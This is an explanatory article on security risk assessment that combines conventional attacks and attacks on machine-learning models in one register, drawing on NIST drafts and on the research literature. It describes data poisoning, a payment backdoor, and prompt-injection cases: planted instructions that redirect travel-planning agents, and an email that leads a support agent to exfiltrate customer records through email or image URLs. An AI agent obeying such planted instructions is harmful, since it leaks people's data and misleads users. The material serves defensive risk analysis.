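The draft applies the phrase to 18 of the 31 subcategories under Govern. For Secure, it gives 6 of the 31 a high priority, 10 a moderate one and 15 a foundational one. Five of the 18 have a high or moderate priority, so the phrase doesn't mean that an outcome is unimportant. For example, monitoring the risks that suppliers pose has a high priority, and the draft explains that the method stays largely the same while the matter remains extremely important. A lender that buys its models can use its existing supplier reviews, provided it carries them out.

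The priorities differ in asset management, the other Identify category that is closely relevant to the lender. Three of its seven outcomes have a high priority for Secure: mapping the flow of data across networks, keeping inventories of data, and managing systems and data throughout their life cycles. The hardware inventory is foundational and needs nothing new. For data, Megas and colleagues want organisations to record where a dataset came from and any alterations to it, because an unexplained alteration could be a sign of poisoning.

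All this supports putting both kinds of attack through one process, but the draft is not entirely consistent. Under GV.RM-06, which calls for a standard method of calculating risk, the draft advises for Secure calculating, categorising and prioritising AI risk differently from the risk of other software, because AI systems behave less predictably. That entry gives no alternative method. Under ID.RA-05, which covers using likelihoods and impacts to rank responses, standard practice applies.

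The two statements are compatible if unpredictability affects the estimates but not how an organisation compares them. The lender may need a wider range for the likelihood of poisoning than for ransomware, and may need to revise that range after each retraining. It can still express both likelihoods as events per year and both losses in dollars.

### What a priority can replace

Megas and colleagues describe rating each subcategory as "a subjective exercise" based on field observations, expert knowledge, or both. They developed the draft from published literature, experts' advice and public working sessions. They expect the right priority to vary with an organisation's needs, environment and risk tolerance.

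These priorities can reasonably replace the first draft of a work plan. A security manager who has never dealt with a machine learning model would otherwise have to read the research and decide alone which parts of the programme need attention. She can instead start from the outcomes the profile marks "1", check which ones the organisation has already achieved, and work on the rest. The shared numbering also helps data scientists and network engineers talk about the same piece of work.

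A priority rating can't replace an estimate of likelihood or damage, because it applies to an activity rather than an event. The "1" for data inventories means that keeping them matters a great deal for securing AI systems, not that data poisoning is likely or would cost more than ransomware. The rating doesn't specify a period of time or a sum of money, and a lender and a restaurant chain start with the same one.

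A manager can't do arithmetic with the priorities. Each one is defined relative to the aim of its own focus area, so a "1" under Secure and a "1" under Thwart don't represent equal amounts of risk. The gap between "1" and "2" also has no fixed size. The priorities aren't meant to reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve, so they contain no information about cost.

Suppose the lender can afford either a system for tracing the origin of its training data or faster backups. Tracing falls under an outcome with a high priority for Secure, which is a good reason to consider it. To choose between the two, the lender needs to know how far tracing would lower the chance of successful poisoning, how much faster backups would save in a ransomware attack, and what each would cost. The draft leaves such trade-offs to the organisation.

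Ranking by priority alone could mislead the lender. ID.RA-05 is only foundational under Secure, yet it is the outcome under which an organisation compares its risks and decides what to do first. A manager who postponed it until every "1" and "2" was complete would have spent most of the budget before comparing the risks.

### A draft with a new name

The profile is unfinished. NIST released the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned to publish a fuller version, the initial public draft, during 2026. In mid-November 2026 the project page still had only the preliminary draft and listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

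By then NIST had retitled the page *Cyber SI Profile*. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, US federal agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "AI". The new term covers the same systems, including ordinary machine learning and text generators, and does not imply that they surpass human intelligence. NIST has applied it retrospectively to working sessions held in spring 2026, but the draft keeps "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, so a search for the profile may need both names.

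NIST held a workshop on the draft in January 2026 and received more than 1,400 comments from the workshop and public consultation combined. According to a preview NIST published, participants supported the project but wanted many changes. They asked for more examples involving agents, which may need special treatment in all three focus areas. They also wanted worked use cases and a format that readers could filter, such as a spreadsheet, instead of long printed tables. Smaller organisations in particular needed help with implementation as well as overall strategy.

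Some of these requests conflict. Participants also warned that overly specific guidance would go out of date as the technology changed, and detailed examples are the most likely to become outdated. NIST could keep the outcomes general and publish the examples separately, where it could revise them more often.

*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, August 2026) lists the profile's stability over time among the main themes, along with governance, the ways attackers can reach AI systems, and ideas for specific guidance based on risk. NIST (2026) also scheduled a working session in April on how to clarify the wording of the priorities and the approach to them.

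In the preview, participants described a common difficulty in testing and managing AI systems, and discussed performance metrics, benchmarks and certification as ways to help. The difficulty with testing is the preview's most relevant complaint for anyone who needs numbers, but better tests would improve only one part of a likelihood estimate, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

### Overlays for choosing countermeasures

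A separate NIST project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), is meant to help users and developers of AI systems decide which countermeasures, or controls, matter most. Each overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, to a particular setting. The planned overlays include ones for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, and groups of agents. The lender could use the predictive AI overlay for its fraud model and the generative AI overlay for its customer-service chatbot.

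The work has moved slowly. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to issue the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. Instead, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January and asked for comments by 13 February. At the end of May, the publication list on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025) contained the 2025 taxonomy of attacks but no overlay.

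NIST intends organisations to use the overlays alongside their existing risk management and controls, and to adopt whichever suggestions suit them. An overlay could save the lender from searching the whole catalogue, but the lender would still have to estimate how much each control reduces the likelihood or the damage of an attack on its own systems.

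## Putting conventional and machine-learning attacks in one register

In both the ISO and NIST procedures, an organisation identifies its risks before it ranks them. At the lender, the network engineers would naturally list ransomware and stolen passwords, while the data scientists would write a separate list of poisoning and evasion. The lender can't rank the entries in the two lists against each other unless they describe the same kind of thing, and it may count some losses twice if the teams record them under different names. It therefore needs one register, built from a shared inventory, with every entry in the same form.

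### Assets and the flows between them

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, list 15 assets in a typical machine learning system. Besides the model and its training process, they include the labelling of the data, the repository of trained models and the monitoring that detects falling accuracy. A smaller organisation can start with six:

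| Asset | At the lender | Outsiders who can influence or reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Recent payments | Any customer, by making payments |
| Labels | "Honest" or "fraudulent", based on disputes | Any customer, by disputing a payment or staying silent |
| Model file | The trained fraud model | Nobody without a break-in |
| Query interface | The service that approves or declines payments | Anyone with a card |
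| Connected tools | Whatever the customer-service chatbot can call | Anyone who chats with it |
| Business decision | Pay, decline or hold for a human check | Anyone who can change what the model sees, learns or returns |

The last row belongs in the inventory, even though it isn't a piece of technology, because the damage occurs there. A wrong answer from the fraud model harms the lender only when the lender acts on it.

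The next step is to draw how data moves between the assets. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a method for assessing AI agents, uses a data flow diagram for this. The diagram shows the system's processes, data stores and outside parties, and its trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that the organisation trusts to different degrees.

The diagram for the fraud model is a loop. A payment arrives, the model assesses it, and the lender pays or declines. The lender then labels the payment according to whether the customer disputes it, and adds it to the data for the next retraining. A fraudster can therefore use the same payment to evade the current model or to poison the next one. An ordinary network diagram would show only a payment arriving at a server.

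### Finding the attacks

Using the diagram, the lender can go through the system part by part and ask what could go wrong. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning published an early example of this approach in January 2020, *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues). The paper divides a generic system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and identifies 78 risks. To show how the components apply to a real system, it maps them onto Google's translation model. The model's raw data includes Wikipedia articles and news sites, and its outputs are sentences in the target language. An engineer who maps her own system this way can then work through the listed risks for each component.

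The list can help find attacks that two teams could each miss. One of the institute's top ten risks is that an attacker intercepts a model's output and changes it. At the lender, an intruder could change "decline" to "approve" before the answer reaches the payment system. The data scientists would find nothing wrong with the model, and the engineers might not know which answer it had given.

McGraw and colleagues also include design flaws that can cause harm without an attacker, such as training a model on its own output. They mention a rumour that Google's translation system once learned from web pages it had translated itself. Their analysis predates the widespread use of language models that can send email or query databases, so the lender needs a newer source on the risks of its chatbot.

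Another approach is to trace the attacker's steps. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains two public catalogues of attackers' methods, ATT&CK for conventional attacks and ATLAS for attacks on AI systems. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) describes how both begin with the attacker's preparations. In ATLAS, these include reading the victim's technical blog, finding out which machine learning tools it uses and acquiring ready-made attack software. Because the catalogues have a similar structure, an assessor can combine methods from both in one attack path, such as phishing from ATT&CK followed by poisoning from ATLAS.

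ATLAS is not complete. Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats, 26 from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from a separate database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. They report several threats that ATLAS did not cover, including the theft of commercial language models through their query interfaces. They used ChatGPT to extract details from more than 300 articles, so their classification depends partly on its accuracy. An assessor can still use ATLAS as a reminder of techniques to consider, but a technique's presence there isn't evidence that criminals often use it.

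### Striking out attacks that the deployment rules out

Many attacks in these sources will not work against a particular system. Bitton and colleagues record what access and knowledge each technique requires, which helps identify the attacks that don't apply. Some evasion attacks, for example, need the model's score, meaning its confidence in each possible answer. Others need only the final decision and a general idea of the model's task. If the lender's payment service returns only "approved" or "declined", the lender can rule out direct attacks that need the score, but not those that need only the decision.

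Van hamme and colleagues apply a similar test to attackers, keeping only those with a credible motive and a viable way in. Their case study covers a developer who runs a small booking service and lets OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, answer customers' emails. They keep a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. The customer has little technical skill, but he can send text to the agent by emailing the support address.

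The lender should strike out an attack only after checking whether a conventional break-in could supply the access it requires. For example, an attack may require full knowledge of the model. Outsiders normally can't read the model file, but a thief who breaks into the server can copy it. The lender should also record why it struck out each attack, because a developer might later add the model's score to the payment service's replies without knowing that a security decision depended on the score being left out.

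### The form of an entry

Each remaining attack goes into the register with an actor, a path, an event and the damage. The event should be something that happens to the business, such as money leaving, a service stopping or customers' records reaching a stranger. "The model is poisoned" and "an attacker controls the server" are steps on the path to an event. Here are two of the lender's entries:

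| Actor | Path | Event | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal ring with many accounts | Small payments ending in 37 cents; monthly retraining; thefts with the same ending | The lender approves a run of payments from stolen cards | Refunds, investigation and retraining |
| Ransomware gang | Phishing; stolen administrator's password; encryption of the payments database | The lender can't process payments | Lost income, recovery work and compensation |

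The lender can compare these two events by likelihood and damage. It couldn't do this if the entries were "backdoor in fraud model" and "payments stop for three days", because a backdoor that nobody uses may cost nothing beyond its removal.

Describing events this way also exposes double counting. Suppose the fraud department's entry for stolen-card losses is based on last year's total, which includes thefts in which a criminal disguised the payment to get past the model. If the data scientists add a separate entry for "evasion of the fraud model", the register will count those losses twice and overstate the risk. The lender can avoid this by treating evasion as one path to the existing event, or by splitting the total between disguised payments and the rest.

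Assigning damage to the steps of an attack path as well as to the outcome also counts it twice. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) avoids this in its assessment of a language-model assistant for healthcare. It rates each step only for how easy it is, and counts the damage once, when the attacker reaches his goal. Hijacking a user session, for instance, is equally difficult whether it leads to leaked patient records or to false medical advice, though the harm is different.

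When several paths lead to the same event, the lender can group them under that event and estimate a likelihood for each, as long as they would cause similar damage. If poisoning would let thefts continue for weeks while other methods usually get one payment through, the lender should record two events with separate damage estimates.

### How an attack graph joins the steps

A table is adequate for a few short attack paths, but it becomes hard to follow when the paths share steps. An attack graph is a diagram of the steps and conditions that lead to an attacker's goal. The attacker needs every incoming condition at an AND point, but only one at an OR point.

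Security specialists were already using attack graphs for conventional networks when Bitton and colleagues extended them to machine learning in 2021. They started with MulVAL, an open-source program that builds such graphs from facts and rules. The facts describe the network, including which programs run on each computer and which programs have known flaws. Under a typical rule, if a program has a certain flaw and an attacker can reach it over the network, the attacker can run their own code on the computer hosting it. MulVAL applies the rules repeatedly to find the paths to an attacker's goal.

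The original program could not represent a file's role in a model, so an intruder who could alter training data appeared to have gained no more than one who could alter any other file. Bitton and colleagues added facts about models, training data, retraining and monitoring, as well as rules for attacks on them. Their rule for one kind of poisoning has ten conditions, including that the attacker can write to the training data and the labels, that the owner keeps retraining the model, and that the attacker can query the model afterwards. An attacker might get that write access through an ordinary break-in, so the graph can connect conventional attacks to attacks on machine learning. Bitton and colleagues knew of no earlier threat analysis framework that covered cyberattacks on machine learning systems. Several later methods develop the same idea.

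### What the experts ranked

The team also needed a way to rate attacks on models, because the usual scores for software flaws didn't cover them. They asked eight experts in security and adversarial machine learning to compare attributes of attacks two at a time, using a nine-level scale. For example, the experts judged whether it is harder for an attacker to get data similar to the model's training data or to control what a sensor measures, and by how much. To limit the number of questions, the team arranged the attributes in a hierarchy and had the experts compare only those at the same level. The team then converted the answers into weights and used these to score each type of attack.

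The experts considered access to the deployed model file the hardest capability to obtain. An attack's requirements affected its overall score more than its impact or success rate did. Evasion and model extraction scored highest when they needed only queries, while poisoning scored fairly low because the attacker must write to the training data.

The eight experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the team regarded as strong. But experts can agree and still be wrong, and this group was rating attacks in general. At the lender, every customer adds to the training data by making payments, so the main reason for poisoning's low score doesn't apply. The lender would do better to use the ranking as a starting point and check each requirement against its own diagram.

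### Two paths in the demonstration

To demonstrate the method, Bitton and colleagues modelled a simplified network with known weaknesses and generated a graph of the ways an attacker could make its machine-learning model give a wrong output. The graph contained two main paths.

On the evasion path, the attacker poses as a client, queries the model and works out an input that fools it. On the poisoning path, he exploits a flaw in the web server and uses the server to reach the database that holds the training data. He then alters the data through a second flaw and waits for the model to retrain on it, which happens every hour.

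The team gave evasion a likelihood of about 0.6 and an impact of 0.33, for a risk of 0.2. For poisoning, they multiplied the likelihoods of the three steps (0.71, 0.61 and 0.35) to get about 0.15. With an impact of 0.66, the risk was 0.1. They concluded that the owner should deal with evasion first, even though poisoning would do more harm, because the poisoner has to exploit more weaknesses.

That conclusion is fragile. The likelihoods come from a table that converts ratings into numbers, so they are not chances per year. The paper is also inconsistent about the last step. Its formula assigns 0.35 to high-performing attacks and 0.71 to low-performing ones, but its demonstration assigns 0.35 to a low-performing attack. The demonstration's version makes more sense, but under the formula as printed, the risk of poisoning would be about 0.2, the same as for the other path.

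The owner also does not have to budget for the riskier path first. Patching the web server could block the poisoning path and would also protect the website, whereas evasion has no comparable patch. The graph itself is the more useful result because it shows that a conventional flaw in a web server can be the first step towards a poisoned model.

### Later graphs and trees

MulVAL can find only attacks that someone has written a rule for. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) compared the rules in all existing extensions with the techniques in ATT&CK to look for gaps.

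*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extended the program to applications in which several language-model agents work together. One test case is a trip planner with three agents. An attacker adds an instruction to the user's request, telling the planner to prefer a particular blog. The first agent passes the instruction on, the second reads hidden text on the blog, and the third writes an itinerary that sends the traveller to a place the attacker chose. No standard database of such weaknesses existed for language models, so the team started its own. At publication it had 44 records, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks, so a graph built from it could easily miss an attack path.

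Nagaraja and Bahsi use attack-defence trees, which are similar to attack graphs but also show where countermeasures would fit. In one tree, an attacker gains control over what reaches the healthcare assistant, for example by hijacking an account or infecting a user's computer, and then injects a malicious prompt. Without countermeasures, this path scores 3.89 for ease of attack, the top of the scale. Filtering prompts and separating instructions from data lower the score to 2.22. Conventional measures alone, such as stronger logins, device security and tighter permissions, lower it to 1.62, and adding the prompt defences doesn't lower it further.

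The researchers based these scores on their judgement of how each measure would change the attack, not on attacks against a working system. The tree also requires the attacker to gain a foothold even when he plants instructions in outside material. Conventional measures may therefore help less with an assistant that reads web pages anyone can edit.

In the OpenClaw study, Van hamme and colleagues show how a countermeasure can block one attack path and leave others open. A malicious customer sends an email telling the agent to look up other customers' records and send them out. The developer can block one way of sending them by cutting off network access for the commands the agent runs. But the agent can still email the records, or hide them in the web address of an image that the developer's chat program fetches automatically. The risk stays at the highest level until the developer also restricts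 whom the agent can email and removes such addresses from its replies.

### A poisoning example with two routes

Suppose an insurer uses a model to approve minor car-repair claims from photographs. It trains the model on its own past claims and a public collection of images. A fraudster wants the model to approve any claim whose photograph contains a particular sticker. The event in the register is the insurer paying a series of false claims.

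The first route begins with phishing. The insurer's analysts estimate a 0.2 chance that someone will steal an employee's password this way in the coming year. If that happens, there is a 0.5 chance that the thief will get into the data store and be able to alter past claims. If he does, there is a 0.3 chance that he will try to poison the model and succeed. The attacker needs all three steps, so the analysts multiply:

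0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03 a year

Each number after the first is the chance that a step succeeds once the previous step has succeeded. The 0.5, for example, is the chance of access for someone who already has a password. If the analysts used the much smaller chance for an outsider without a password, they would count the difficulty of stealing one twice.

The second route avoids the insurer's network. The fraudster adds doctored photographs to the public collection and waits for the insurer to train on them. The analysts put the chance of success at 0.02 a year. All these figures are invented, and a real insurer would need evidence for each.

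Either route is enough to cause the event. Adding the two chances gives 0.05, but this counts the years in which both routes succeed twice. If the routes are independent, the analysts can work out the chance that both fail and subtract it from one:

1 − (0.97 × 0.98) = 0.0494

The combined chance is about 0.049 a year, or roughly once in 20 years. The routes may not be independent, since the same fraudster could try both, but this matters little here. The chance would be 0.05 if the routes never succeeded in the same year, and 0.03 if the public route succeeded only in years when the phishing route did.

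If the insurer introduces login keys that halve the chance of successful phishing, from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of an attack succeeding by the first route falls to 0.015 and the combined chance falls to about 0.035. This cuts the risk of a poisoned model by about 30% without changing the model or its training data.

Better logins can't reduce the risk below 0.02, because they don't affect the public photographs. If the insurer instead screened all its training data and halved the chance of success on both routes, the combined chance would fall to about 0.025. But a ransomware gang could also use a stolen password, so the login keys would lower the likelihood of ransomware in the register too. When the insurer compares the keys with screening, it should count both benefits but the purchase price only once.

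## Estimating how likely an attack is

The insurer's analysts put a number on every step of an attack, and a real firm would need evidence for each number. That evidence is easier to find if analysts follow SP 800-30 and estimate how many attempts to expect in a year separately from the chance that an attempt succeeds against the system as the firm runs it.

How likely criminals are to attempt an attack depends on what they want and what else they could do with their time, so the evidence comes from incident records, surveys and investigators. The chance that an attempt succeeds depends mostly on the firm's own system, much of which its engineers can test themselves. A firm that estimates only the overall likelihood tends to rely on whatever evidence it has most of, which for attacks on models is usually laboratory research.

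### What counts as one attempt

Suppose a fraud ring sends the lender 50 disguised payments over a weekend. The payment engineers might count 50 attempts, while the fraud investigators count the campaign as one. Either count can work if the chance of success is estimated for the same unit. The campaign is the more convenient unit here because the lender wants to know how often a ring gets money out.

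The choice makes a large difference. If each payment has a 5% chance of passing and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 passes is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

An analyst who expected one campaign a year and multiplied that by 5% would understate the likelihood by a factor of about 18. If the lender noticed the ring and blocked it after ten payments, the chance would fall to 40%. Real attempts aren't independent, because the ring learns from each refusal and the lender's staff may learn from each payment they catch.

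### What a laboratory success rate leaves out

A laboratory success rate measures how often an attack works when someone attempts it, not how likely an attempt is. It also isn't the chance of success against a deployed system, because the researchers gave the attacker a certain level of access and probably tested the model without other defences.

An attacker's level of access can by itself greatly change the chance of success. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites a 2021 evaluation in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything about it.

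*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) stresses that a deployed model is also usually one part of a larger system. One of its examples is Facebook's spam detection, which the slides for the conference talk show as a series of layers, each mixing machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on sending many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The final decision draws on several layers and comes with a delay. An attacker has to get past all the layers, so testing the bottom model alone leaves out most of what an attack requires.

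The lender can include these factors in its own estimate. Suppose an outsider's disguised payment gets past the fraud model 30% of the time, and spending limits and human checks then stop 60% of those payments. The chance that a payment gets past all these defences is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. The lender has to estimate the 60% from payments that got past the model. Staff may catch a much larger share of ordinary thefts, but a payment disguised to look normal to the model may look normal to them too.

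### What practitioners reported in 2022

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to find out how often attacks on models happen. It collected 139 completed anonymous questionnaires from people who work with machine learning. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and by messaging members of online communities, and did not pay them.

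They asked whether participants had ever experienced a circumvention of an AI-based workflow or system. Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, said yes. The researchers then asked for a short description, and sorted the answers as follows:

| What the participant described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion or poisoning | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another conventional attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
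| Too little to classify | 9 |

Only 3.6% of the sample described something specific to machine learning, and some of those cases may not have been attacks. Two of the three evasion reports concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the participants doubted anyone had caused deliberately. In one of the two poisoning reports, a partner firm's employees, who feared losing their jobs to automation, stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. A risk register that listed only outside criminals would not have covered that case.

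Near the end of their paper, Grosse and colleagues refer to "our 16% exposure" without explaining how they calculated it. Readers could easily mistake this figure for the yearly chance of an attack. Elsewhere in the paper, "exposure" means the answers to the question about circumventions, so the 16% appears to be a slightly different version of the 17.3%, the share of respondents who had ever encountered a circumvention, including data breaches and stolen computing power.

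That result can't be converted into a yearly frequency, because the question specified no period and eight of the 24 had seen more than four circumventions. At least 56 participants worked for organisations that were only starting to develop models or were still moving them into production, so they had little to attack. Another 35 were academics without industry experience, which may have lowered the count further. But people who had experienced an attack may have been keener to fill in the form. The researchers also note that the 16% doesn't account for deployments in which an attack would be virtually impossible.

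The participants' reasons for dismissing attacks are more useful to an assessor than the percentage. The most common reason for considering poisoning irrelevant was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data, which concerns whether an attack would succeed. Eight participants doubted that any attacker would be motivated enough to try. A firm can check who has access to its training data much more easily than it can check attackers' motives.

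### Simpler means than research assumes

Much of the research on evasion is about attackers who compute gradients, which show which small changes to an input shift a model's output most. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the cheapest method that works, usually something simpler, and that this explains the small number of reported cases.

Researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then studied a commercial phishing detector, a case that NIST's taxonomy cites. Most of the pages that the detector classified with low confidence were simply unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have known for decades.

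The case doesn't show how often pages evade the detector, because the researchers studied only some of the pages the detector was unsure about. They would have missed any page that fooled it completely.

In a 2021 competition, teams tried to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers often use the number of queries to measure the effort an attack takes, and by that measure the winners' attack was better. A criminal with little time might still prefer the third-placed team's attack. Of 88 papers on attacks against models that appeared at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour.

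The slides end by returning to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients, with the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)", which is a fair summary of the evidence. That evidence supports a low estimate of how likely gradient-based attacks are, but the lender would be wrong to apply the estimate to evasion as a whole. A fraud ring that can disguise its payments by keeping them small and using familiar shops can cause the same loss without computing gradients.

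### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The survey and the argument about simple attackers both date from 2022, and neither covers prompt injection. Researchers have since tested some of the same claims but have produced few counts of attacks.

Raff and colleagues reviewed cases that others had described as real-world attacks on machine learning. They started with the case studies in MITRE's ATLAS, removed those without independent details and those that relied on human effort alone, and added some prominent research papers. This left eight examples. They gave several reasons to discount such cases, such as that the attacker might have had an easier way to achieve the same thing, or that researchers might have carried out the attack without malice. They also searched for poisoning by attackers who lacked full knowledge of the target and found no examples.

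From this review and their own experience, they judged the rate of poisoning to be close to zero for an average company, and the rate of evasion to be low or medium if the attacker has limited knowledge. These ratings are opinions, and the lead author works for the security company CrowdStrike. The review also leaves out the simple attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues consider most common, because they removed cases that relied on human effort, such as the corruption of Microsoft's Tay. The lender isn't average in its exposure to poisoning, since every customer adds to its training data.

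*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), a paper on models that detect network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade such a system. It also argues, sensibly, that the attack would be difficult because outsiders can neither see the model's parameters nor query it. But the citation doesn't add a new search for evidence, so an analyst should date the finding to 2022.

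Setting up decoys is a more direct way to measure attempts. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy AI agents that the company deployed to watch how real attackers probe them. Conventional security teams have long used decoys this way. Every contact with a decoy is suspicious, so the operator can count attempts without sorting them from ordinary traffic. The count mainly covers attackers who scan for any available target. It misses, for example, a group that has chosen a particular lender, because that group has no reason to probe another organization's decoys.

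### What the conventional figures measure

Much more data is available on conventional threats. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on more than 31,000 security incidents from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurance brokers. More than 22,000 of the incidents were breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches, up from 44% a year earlier. Attackers first got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of cases, by phishing in 16% and by abusing credentials, such as stolen passwords, in 13%.

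ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, analysed 8,257 incidents from 2025, collected mainly from open sources, according to Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026). Distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a service with traffic from many computers, made up 51.3% of the incidents, and unauthorised access 39.5%. DDoS attacks rarely expose data, so most of them never appear among Verizon's breaches. A manager who read only one of the reports could misjudge which attacks are common.

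Neither set of percentages is a likelihood. Verizon recorded 1,300 breaches in finance and insurance, but calculating a yearly rate also requires the number of firms where the contributors would have heard about a breach. If that number was 13,000, the rate was roughly 10% a year, and if it was 130,000, the rate was 1%. Finance and banking accounted for 5.6% of ENISA's incidents, or about 460, but the number of institutions is also unknown.

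An attack type's share of incidents can also change when its frequency doesn't. In ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, which presents the previous edition, DDoS attacks made up 77% of incidents. The fall to 51.3% might mean fewer DDoS attacks, more attacks of other kinds, or a change in what the agency managed to collect.

The lender can still use the shares of breaches to check its own estimates. Its analysts expect 0.2 successful ransomware attacks a year. If ransomware accounts for about half of all breaches, they should expect around 0.4 breaches a year, or four in ten years. If the lender has recorded only one breach in the past decade, the ransomware estimate is probably too high, unless some breaches went unnoticed. The check is rough, because ransomware that only encrypts files may not count as a breach, and the 48% figure covers all industries.

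No such check is available for poisoning or evasion. Verizon's summary has no category for attacks on models. AI appears in it mainly as a tool for attackers and as an outside service to which employees upload company data without permission.

### Which incidents reach a database

An attack on a model enters a public database only if someone notices that the model went wrong, works out that an attacker caused it, and decides to publish. Ransomware gangs announce themselves because they want payment, but a poisoned fraud model just approves some thefts, which the lender may record as ordinary losses. Grosse and colleagues found that even the people closest to the systems often couldn't tell an attack from an ordinary fault.

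Firms also have reasons not to disclose attacks. A lender that described how someone had fooled its fraud model would embarrass itself and help the next fraudster. Investigators need the model's inputs and outputs as evidence, but those records may contain customers' private details. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that participants in a NIST workshop raised the same conflict. NIST plans to adapt its incident-response guidance for AI and to examine what organisations should log and report, but has set no deadlines. Until organisations keep comparable records, incident counts will partly reflect which organisations keep good logs.

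Some selection works in the opposite direction. Researchers and security companies gain attention by publishing new attacks, so a catalogue that includes their work will grow even if criminals do nothing. More than half of the threats that Foundjem and colleagues collected came from research papers. The size of such a catalogue is therefore a poor measure of danger, because it mostly reflects the amount of research.

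### Learning from an absence of incidents

Suppose ten lenders with similar fraud models pool their records for the past five years, and none has found a poisoning attack. Together they have 50 system-years without an event, which limits how high the likelihood of an attack can reasonably be but doesn't show that it is zero.

If attacks occur independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in 50 system-years is e^(−50*r*). At a rate of 0.2, which is the lender's own estimate for poisoning, the chance would be about one in 22,000, so the records would be very hard to reconcile with the estimate. As the rate falls, a clean record becomes less surprising. The usual convention is to stop where the chance reaches 5%:

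e^(−50*r*) = 0.05, so *r* = 3.0 ÷ 50 = 0.06

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 6% a year. This uses the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that approximates the bound as three divided by the number of system-years.

That calculation assumes that the lenders would have detected every attack. If they detect only one in five, the 50 system-years provide as much information as ten with perfect detection, and the bound rises to 3.0 ÷ 10, or 0.3 attacks a year. This corresponds to a 26% chance of at least one attack in a year, because some years would have more than one. The lender's estimate of 0.2 is now below the bound.

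| System-years without a detected event | All attacks detected | Half detected | One in five detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 60% | No useful limit |
| 50 | 6% | 12% | 30% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3% |

The detection rate thus matters as much as the number of years, and firms know much less about it. The lenders could measure it by planting harmless patterns in copies of their training data and seeing how many the staff find. If they plant 20 and the staff find four, the best estimate is 20%. But with so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%, which puts the bound between 14% and about 100% a year.

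A manager who entered the 30% upper bound in the register as a best estimate would treat a lack of data as evidence of danger, and the firm would spend more on an attack the less it knew about it. The system-years must also come from comparable systems. Records from ten lenders that train only on data no customer can influence would not reassure a lender that retrains every month on customers' payments. If all ten bought their model from one supplier, a single attack could hit them together, so their records would provide less information than 50 independent years.

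The lender can apply the same arithmetic to its own traffic. Raff and colleagues recommend that firms audit a random sample of a model's predictions, partly because the results put an upper limit on the share of inputs that are attacks. If careful reviewers check 3,000 random payments and find no disguised theft, the share is probably below 0.1%. But if the lender handles ten million payments a year, 0.1% is still 10,000 payments. Random audits can therefore rule out common attacks but are likely to miss rare ones.

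### Making expert estimates easier to check

With so few records, organisations usually rely on people's judgement to estimate attack attempts, but they can collect those judgements in a way that exposes mistakes.

Analysts should write down their estimates separately before discussing them, because otherwise the group tends to adopt the most senior person's guess. Suppose the lender asks how many poisoning attempts to expect in the coming year. A fraud investigator answers 0.8, a data scientist 0.3 and a network engineer 0.4. The lender's register records the average, 0.5, but the reason for the disagreement may be more useful. If the investigator knows of a fraud ring that kept hundreds of idle accounts open for months, the others should hear about it and revise their estimates.

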